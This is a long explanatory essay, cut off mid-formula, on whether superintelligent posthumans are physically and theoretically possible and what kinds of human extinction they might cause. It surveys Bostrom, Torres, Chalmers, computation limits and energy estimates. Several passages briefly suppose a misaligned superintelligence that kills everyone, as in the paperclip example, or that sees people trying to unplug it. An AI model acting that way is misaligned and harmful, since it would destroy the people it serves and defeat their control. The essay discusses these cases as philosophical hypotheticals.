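# Superintelligent posthumanism: whether it can be achieved and whether it would end in human extinction

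## What do "posthuman", "superintelligence" and "human extinction" mean?

Superintelligent posthumanism is the prospect that beings far more intelligent than any human will take over from humans as the leading form of intelligent life. These beings might be altered humans or artificial intelligences (AIs) that humans built. Some people want this to happen, including transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. Others expect much the same development but fear that it would kill everyone. The two groups sometimes use the same words to mean different things, and "extinction" causes the most confusion.

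### Posthumans and superintelligences

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and the ability to understand and appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. Bostrom does not claim that the list is complete or that its items are sharply separate.

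A being needs only one such capacity to count as posthuman. A woman who stayed fit for 400 years with an ordinary mind would be posthuman in this sense, but not a superintelligence. The capacity must exceed the best that present humans can reach, so a pill that lifted an average student to the level of a great physicist would not produce a posthuman. Bostrom's own sketch of a posthuman life goes well past that point. Its subject celebrates a 170th birthday feeling stronger than ever, and talks with friends in a language, grown out of English, that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have. Transhumanists also use the term "transhuman", which Sorgner's *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* describes as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman.

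A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition follows Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It requires breadth, so a chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify. Neither would a system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not run a company or win over a hostile stranger. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is superintelligence in a machine. It is far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that roughly matches human abilities in all domains.

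An ASI might outdo people by thinking faster, or by thinking things that they cannot. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes a machine with both advantages, though the philosopher Émile P. Torres doubts that such a scenario will happen. The machine processes information millions of times faster than a brain, so human affairs look nearly frozen to it. Torres writes that someone reaching to unplug it would seem to take centuries, but this is an overstatement. At five million times human speed, a three-second reach would seem to last about six months. Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, compares the second advantage to the gap between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees lack the means to understand human philosophy or the complexities of human society, and humans may be just as unable to understand posthumans.

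An ASI is itself a posthuman under the 2008 definition, since its cognition would far exceed any human's. This is broader than the everyday sense of the word, and in *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom uses "posthuman" more narrowly to mean a radically enhanced human. The broader sense is useful because one word covers both the altered descendants of humans and the machines humans build.

"Posthumanism" has a different meaning in the humanities. There it is often called critical posthumanism, and it questions the idea that humans are self-contained rational subjects set apart from animals and machines. Bostrom says that N. Katherine Hayles, one of its best-known writers, uses "a completely different concept" of the posthuman.

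### Changing humans, building machines, or both

People could try to become superintelligent posthumans by changing themselves. Proposed methods include genetic engineering, therapies against ageing, and implants that connect the brain to a computer. The most radical is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail for a computer to run it as a working mind. All these methods start from existing people or their children, so the resulting posthumans could trace their origins to particular humans.

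Building an ASI from scratch needs no such line. Engineers make a machine and improve it, or it improves itself, until it surpasses everyone, while humans stay as they are. This difference matters a lot for extinction. If people transform themselves, the beings who take over are the former humans or their offspring. Building a successor creates two populations from the start, and the weaker one is subject to whatever the stronger one does.

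A hybrid route combines the two. Engineers first build an ASI that is aligned, meaning that its goals are the ones its makers intended and humans would endorse. The ASI then solves the problems in biology and neuroscience that human researchers had not, and transforms the people who want to be transformed. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes a similar hope among technologists, who expect AGI to lead to a world without disease or ageing and perhaps to a digital afterlife. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was one of 25 people who by 2018 had signed up with a company called Nectome to have their brains preserved, and he has said he is pretty sure that minds will be digitized in his lifetime. If the ASI turns out to be misaligned, with goals that its makers did not intend and humans would not endorse, nobody can count on it to carry out the transformation.

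### Three kinds of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement does not specify what would go extinct. Most readers will take it to mean the species *Homo sapiens*, but Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what they mean by "humanity".

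Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status (roughly, how much a being matters for its own sake), even if those descendants are not biological. Torres points out that these definitions affect what counts as human extinction, even in the minimal sense that there were humans at one time and there are none later. Suppose an ASI kills all eight billion people on Earth and continues to exist. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity has survived, because the ASI is intelligent and comes from Earth. Under Greaves and MacAskill's, the answer depends on whether the ASI counts as a descendant and has at least comparable moral status.

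Torres distinguishes several types of extinction, three of which matter here. *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, whether or not it leaves successors. *Final extinction* is terminal extinction with no successors. *Normative extinction* happens if humanity has successors but they lack an attribute one considers important, such as consciousness. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, whether or not it resembles us or wishes us well.

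If the whole population uploaded into computers over a few decades, except for one woman who refused and died in old age without children, *Homo sapiens* would be gone even though no one had been killed. This would be terminal extinction, at least if the uploads never used stored genomes to bring biological humans back. It would not be final extinction, because the uploads would remain. Whether it would be normative extinction depends on whether running a copy of a brain produces any experience, which an outside observer might find very hard to establish. If experience is the attribute that matters, uploads that had it would prevent normative extinction, while uploads that talked and joked like the people they copied but experienced nothing would not.

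The table compares this future with some others. The column for normative extinction is based on consciousness as the attribute that matters, and someone who cared about a different attribute might fill it in differently.

| Future | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads, the last biological human dies childless, the uploads are conscious | yes | no | no |
| The same, but the uploads are not conscious | yes | no | yes |
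| A misaligned ASI without consciousness kills everyone and goes on making paperclips | yes | no | yes |
| A virus kills everyone and no successor remains | yes | yes | no |
| Conscious posthumans appear and ordinary humans live on beside them | no | no | no |

These terms can differ greatly from ordinary usage. In the paperclip row, which adapts an example of Torres's, a machine that kills every human does not cause final extinction, because the machine is itself a successor.

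Writers have not used the scheme's terms uniformly. A comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, explaining the assumptions of a survey, restricts "terminal extinction" to cases with no successors, which Torres elsewhere calls final extinction. The same comment uses "phyletic extinction" for the case where *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. Torres devised the distinctions while accusing many transhumanists, and many of those who warn about AI, of caring only about final and normative extinction and not about the species itself. That accusation needs its own evidence, but the definitions are usable whether or not it is true. Whether becoming posthuman would amount to dying out in any sense that matters is a separate dispute that definitions can't settle.

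### Existential catastrophe

An "existential catastrophe" is an event that destroys humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, so the term covers more than extinction, though it is often treated as a synonym. Besides extinction, the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and some more esoteric dystopias, either of which people could live through. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that Bostrom's definition includes survivable events if they permanently and drastically compromise our potential. A figure for the risk of existential catastrophe is therefore not a figure for the risk that everyone dies, although newspapers often report it as one.

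The term "existential catastrophe" carries a judgement about what humanity's potential is, so an existential catastrophe and terminal extinction can each happen without the other. Torres quotes Bostrom's view that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". On that view, *Homo sapiens* might live in comfort for a million years and the outcome could still be a catastrophe, because nobody ever became posthuman. If instead the last biological human died but conscious, flourishing uploads lived on, someone with the same outlook might see no existential catastrophe.

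People who agree that extinction would be a catastrophe can disagree about why. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Some people may object only to the suffering and early deaths in the process, while others also object to the condition because it prevents future people from living. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live over another ten million years on Earth. In the uploading example, the process harms nobody, so someone who objects only to Going Extinct would have no objection.

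### A short history

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the central idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that thinking machines, humanity's "artificial progeny", would take its place. He described himself as someone "who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". In a 1993 talk, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when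 superhuman intelligence arrives. He expected people to have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years and the human era to end shortly afterwards, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived later than 2030.

Academic philosophy took up the subject more slowly. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted possible futures into four families: extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers; plateau, in which the human condition settles at some level; and posthumanity. Because this scheme treats extinction and posthumanity as alternatives, a world of uploads with no biological humans left would count as posthumanity for Bostrom, whereas for Torres it would be a terminal extinction. The industry took up the subject later still. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued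 existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, and in January 2025 he wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had by then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### The chain of claims

The forecast that superintelligence will be the end of humanity joins three claims:

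1. Superintelligent posthumans, whether altered humans or machines, are possible.
2. Somebody will in fact build one or become one.
3. Humans will then cease to exist.

Each claim assumes the previous one, so the uncertainty compounds. For illustration, someone who gave the first claim a probability of 90%, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 30% if both are true would give the whole forecast about 19%. An argument for one claim is also not an argument for the others. Bostrom's 2008 case that posthuman life could be very good expressly sets aside whether anyone can achieve it and what it would risk. In the 2009 paper, he partly connects the first claim to the second with the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology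 could provide. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it, so people could still refuse. The third claim depends on what kind of extinction is meant, because evidence that *Homo sapiens* would disappear does not show that nothing of value would follow it.

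## Do the laws of physics allow a superintelligence?

Every known mind and computer uses energy, takes up space and gives off heat, so physics limits how much it can compute. The known limits are many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the human brain, so they don't rule out a superintelligence. If they were only slightly above the brain, nobody could build or become a superintelligence, and the forecast that one will end humanity would be wrong. A more serious objection is that a superintelligence made from today's chips might need more electricity than humanity can generate.

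### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit of information (a single 0 or 1). Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit exists because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0, a trace of the old value must therefore remain, either in another part of the memory or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

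The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's bound, that power would cover about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

A computer can avoid giving off some of this heat, because the bound applies only to steps that lose information. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, contrasts two basic operations. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of input bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps, which keep enough information to run backwards, so in principle computing need not give off any heat.

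In practice, reversible computing would reduce the energy a computation needs, but not to zero. A reversible machine fills up with intermediate results, which it has to store or undo by running backwards. It also has to erase its errors, which again takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine supplied with unlimited blank memory could record information with almost no heat, but only because the energy to blank that memory was spent elsewhere. For a machine that reuses its memory, they put the limit at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, and they show that the machine's heat output also limits how much it can learn about its surroundings. This limit is very loose, since the minimum energy for learning 10¹⁵ bits is about three millionths of a joule.

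### The top speed of a kilogram of matter

Landauer's bound concerns heat, but there is also a limit on computing speed. The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed an early version of it in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). A computer has to tell its signals apart, and he treated each reading of a signal as a measurement of energy. Quantum theory says that measuring energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt such that ΔE × Δt is at least h, Planck's constant. A computer of mass m could use at most mc² of energy for signals, the energy equivalent of its entire mass. Dividing mc² by h gives the maximum number of bits it can process per second. Bremermann, who called this result a conjecture, rounded it up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram.

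Under this limit, a computer as massive as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, so no computer will ever play by checking them all. Chess programs beat every human without doing so, and a superintelligence would likewise need good methods as well as speed.

Lloyd started from a firmer result, a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors wouldn't raise this limit, because each would get less energy and run more slowly. Memory is also limited by the number of distinct states the matter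 can be in. Lloyd calculated a limit of about 2 × 10³¹ bits for a kilogram of matter occupying one litre.

Nobody expects to build this computer. Its memory would be a plasma at over half a billion degrees, and Lloyd remarks that "packaging issues alone" make it unlikely. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. He also calculated that a computer storing about one bit in each ordinary atom, and using electromagnetic forces to process them, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

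### How the brain compares

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does on its 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. He measured this in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by considering how finely a computer would have to model the brain's signalling to reproduce what the brain can do. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina. He then used Landauer's bound and the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit, and looked briefly at how much information brain cells send one another.

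Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He consulted over 30 experts, found no consensus, and warned that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates also assume enough memory and the right software, which might be very hard to create. Even if one floating point operation took 100,000 of Lloyd's elementary steps, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would still be 20 orders of magnitude faster than Carlsmith's central estimate.

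Present machines are much closer to the brain. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second at 946 megawatts, the power of about 47 million brains. These figures are the maximum power the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

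Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s, Nvidia chips that each peak at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the site would match 1.4 million brains while using as much power as 47 million. Its hardware would therefore be about 34 times less efficient than the brain, using roughly 700 watts to match one. If the brain's work takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chips are already about three times more efficient than the brain, but if it takes 10¹⁷, they are about 3,400 times less efficient. These comparisons use the chips' peak rates, which real programs seldom reach.

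### The energy argument against superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far more pessimistic figure. They compare thinking to pulling a cart. A car and an ox are very different, but moving the cart a given distance takes the same work. In their view, any machine as intelligent as a human must likewise carry out computation as complex as a brain's, and silicon is hopelessly inefficient at this. They express the power needed in what they call the ERASI equation:

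E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power one brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of people the machine has to match, and s is the margin by which it must beat them.

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 30,000 to get f = 2.7 × 10¹³. They set G at 8 billion, since human achievements are collective, and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

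The result is 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output and more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022, which was about 1.2 × 10¹² watts. If the machine has to beat only one person, the figure drops to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times American capacity.

The paper divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10⁸, but the correct result is 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting the error makes the totals four times smaller, which does not change the conclusion. The argument depends much more on two assumptions, one about biological detail and one about population.

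Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. The cart comparison is misleading because different methods can take very different numbers of steps to do the same job. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical directory of a million entries could read them one at a time, or could find it in about 20 looks by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the name. Most of the computation in a detailed simulation also goes into modeling the physics of the parts. For example, a supercomputer could simulate every electron in a pocket calculator, but the simulated calculator would still only do arithmetic.

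They reply that crude model neurons are not enough, because a single neuron can perform complex computations and its internal chemistry also processes information. They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, which would not close the gap. But their figures imply that simulating a human brain in real time needs about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, which is 440 times the level that Carlsmith thought had less than a 10% chance of being necessary. Both positions rest on judgements about which biological details matter for thought, and neuroscience has not settled that.

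The AI systems of 2026 are evidence against the pessimistic figure. On the ERASI numbers, the 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle would support only as much thinking as about 320,000 neurons, or a third of a honeybee's brain. Companies use sites of this size to run systems that hold conversations, write working software and solve hard mathematics problems, usually for many customers at once. Stiefel and Coggan would not count this as evidence, because they don't accept success at particular tasks, including writing text, as proof of human-like intelligence. That is reasonable for a chess program, but the more kinds of work a machine can do, the harder it is to argue that it lacks the computing power to think.

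The population assumption is weaker still as a test for superintelligence. A superintelligence has to far outdo the best individual humans, which it could do without matching everyone's brains combined. Most of the 8 billion are not working on the same problem, and many who are duplicate each other's work. Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people don't produce ten times the output of one. They have a point that large groups do the work of science and industry, so a machine that had to replace all of it might need the computing power of millions of people. The factor of three can support the opposite conclusion. If a brain three times the size is enough to separate humans from chimpanzees, a large advance in intelligence may need only a modest increase in power.

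### How much room is left

Stiefel and Coggan do not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle. They suggest that machines built from organic molecules, on biological principles, might escape the problem. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the separate question of how much conventional computing could still improve. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts both the amount of computing and how well the software uses it.

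Forethought puts present chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule. Improvements within the current type of technology could raise this by a factor of about 200. Forethought also assumes that each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, in which case Landauer's bound allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about six orders of magnitude above present chips. Reversible computing might exceed that. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which would also be far below the bound.

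Engineers may not be able to reach Landauer's bound, because it leaves out the energy needed to move signals along wires and to work quickly. The brain may be much closer to the best practical design than to the best theoretical one. But a superintelligence wouldn't have to be efficient, because a data centre can draw a gigawatt, far more power than a brain can get from food.

Forethought estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, but this estimate is shakier. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which matches a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for some 30 years. In March 2025 Forethought guessed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Human learning is also far from ideal, since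 people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution never searched for the best possible learning method. Two researchers estimate that learning could be another four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than it is in humans. Adding the five gives a range of 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle. The four-to-ten range is a judgement and isn't derived from any law of physics, and Forethought describes its analysis as a rough research note.

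It also considers making more chips. AI's share of the world's electricity could grow perhaps a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI by five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more.

### Waste heat

Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the need to shed this heat will become the main limit on AI within decades, ahead of data or money. They distinguish coal, gas and nuclear fuel, which add heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, from solar panels and wind turbines, which mostly redirect energy the Sun was already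 delivering.

Zhu and Zhu give no figure for how much heat the Earth could take, but a rough estimate is possible. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Adding 1% to that would take about 1.2 million one-gigawatt data centres and would warm the planet by roughly two thirds of a degree, before any knock-on effects. Waste heat is therefore a distant limit for the planet as a whole, but it would rule out the larger ERASI machine. Running 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts on Earth would heat the surface to about 23,000 °C, several times hotter than the surface of the Sun.

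Moving data centres into space would keep their heat away from the Earth, but they would have to radiate all of it, because a vacuum can't carry heat away by contact. Zhu and Zhu expect this to require radiating fins covering several square kilometres. They don't want growth to stop, partly because they think AI could save more energy elsewhere than it uses, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. They offer no measurements to support this.

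### What the limits rule out

A superintelligent machine might be impossible under any technology, impossible with present hardware, or possible but expensive. The table uses a reworked ERASI equation to separate these cases. It keeps the margin of three and varies the number of people the machine must match and the amount of computing treated as equivalent to one brain. For present chips, it uses the efficiency of those in Colossus 2, and for Landauer's bound, it uses Forethought's figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

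| People to match | FLOP/s per brain | Power with present chips | Power at Landauer's bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 2 kilowatts | 0.1 milliwatts | affordable |
| 1 | 10²¹ | 2 gigawatts | 100 watts | expensive |
| 10 million | 10¹⁵ | 20 gigawatts | 1 kilowatt | very expensive |
| 8 billion | 10¹⁵ | 16 terawatts | 800 kilowatts | impossible with present hardware |
| 1 | 4.4 × 10²³ (detailed simulation) | 0.9 terawatts | 44 kilowatts | impossible with present hardware |
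| 8 billion | 4.4 × 10²³ (detailed simulation) | 7 billion terawatts | 350 terawatts | impossible with present hardware |

None of these machines would break a law of physics. Even the most demanding one, at Landauer's bound, would use about 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The machines in the bottom half of the table are out of reach for now. The smallest of these would take about three quarters of American generating capacity, and the largest would need millions of times more power than humanity produces from all sources.

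The figures cover only the operations needed to run a mind, not the training that produces one. They also can't show that three times a person's computing power would amount to superintelligence. If the top row is roughly right, a machine with the raw computing power to outthink a person would use about as much electricity as a kettle, but nobody yet has the software.

The two-gigawatt machine is within current construction plans. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, a site may divide its capacity among many jobs.

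## Are there reasons of principle why machines could not surpass human intelligence?

The laws of physics allow machines with far more computing power than a brain, but computing power alone is not enough to produce a mind. Some philosophers and scientists think that another obstacle, such as a theorem of logic or the complexity of the brain, would prevent machines from becoming superintelligent however much computing power they had.

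The simplest evidence against such reasons of principle is the human brain, which is about 1.4 kilograms of matter and can think. Human-level intelligence must therefore be physically possible. That doesn't show that people could build an intelligence out of other materials, or that anything could be much more intelligent than a human.

### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to fill both gaps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which makes it a demanding version of superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

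1. AI will arrive.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers's premises together imply that AI++ will arrive. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and he adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war that destroys the technology or a government ban on the research. If people lacked the ability to build AI, that would not be a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

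Chalmers expects AI mainly because the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey natural laws. People should eventually be able to emulate those parts closely enough to reproduce how a person behaves. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can leave aside whether the emulation would be conscious. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

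Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it appears on only one planet in a trillion. Anyone asking how hard it is to evolve would still live on such a planet, so the fact that it evolved here is little evidence of how easily it evolves. In *The Singularity*, a second article that answers 26 commentaries on the original, Chalmers accepts that this worry is serious enough to give evolution a secondary role.

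The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says biological reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning program or train it for longer. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if humans were already at the limit of possible intelligence, since evolution would have had to reach that limit very recently.

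The step to AI++, which relies on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, is the least secure. Chalmers points out that such an explosion requires a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence of them fails.

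A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose we train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training other teachers. The superteacher could train an even better one, so there should be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that the limits of pupils' brains would reduce the gains, but machines that design other machines might not face the same limits. The parody still shows that the ability to make a better version of oneself does not guarantee runaway growth.

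Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. He adds that greater speed might be nearly as good. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years would be far beyond any human, even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

Together, these considerations make a good case that machines could match and then exceed humans, and a weaker case that they could exceed us as far as we exceed mice. An argument of principle against this has to show that no machine could outperform people at virtually everything. Several of the best-known arguments would at most rule out a perfect mind or a human-like one.

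### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system F, he constructed a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved it, F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

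The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. A computer follows fixed rules, so the theorems it can prove are those of some system F. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the Gödel sentence for F is true, although the computer cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can carry out.

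However, the mathematician knows the sentence is true only if she knows that F is consistent. It is easy to believe that the axioms of ordinary arithmetic are consistent, but a program that matched a whole human mind would be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it whether it would ever contradict itself. The mathematician can still say that if F is consistent, then the sentence is true, but a computer running F can prove the same thing.

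Humans also have blind spots of this kind. For example, everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but this has no bearing on how intelligent he was.

Chalmers also replies that even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers, engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain, since Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism. Selmer Bringsjord objected that an ordinary computer could never create something beyond the power of ordinary computers, so AI could never lead to AI++. But Chalmers sees no reason why AI++ would need such powers. Mice and Einstein might both be doing ordinary computation, despite the huge difference in their intelligence.

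If the Gödel argument were sound, it would show that no conventional computer could reproduce all of human mathematical insight. A computer could still be better than people at medicine, engineering and persuasion. It could even be better at most mathematics, since mathematicians rarely need to settle sentences like Gödel's.

### Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the brain. As Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on a long history rather than on the last step or two, and averaging over time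 or space loses information about it. They say that no known type of mathematical model can predict such a system.

Rapaport objects to the word "known", because showing that current mathematics fails does not show that all possible mathematics would. He also notes that the experts on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite disagree with them and describe such systems as "algorithmic".

His other objection is that AGI does not need perfect predictions. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement even if it sometimes crashed. A machine also does not have to work the way the brain does, as long as it can perform the task.

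Predicting a system is also different from building another of the same kind. A weather model can produce realistic weather, with storms that form and move much as real storms do, even though it can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months from now. Similarly, a machine might think well even if no one could predict what a particular person will think next.

Landgrebe and Smith also apply their argument to language. They call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and say that no adequate training material for it exists. Companies have since trained systems on large samples of text, and these systems now converse on almost any subject. This may not count as mastery, but it is much more than their argument would lead one to expect. If the argument were sound, it would mainly count against whole brain emulation, especially if the copy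 had to do exactly what the original would have done.

### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that a program that thinks like a human could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

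Their proof features an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her data are flawless examples of situations that people face and what people do in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

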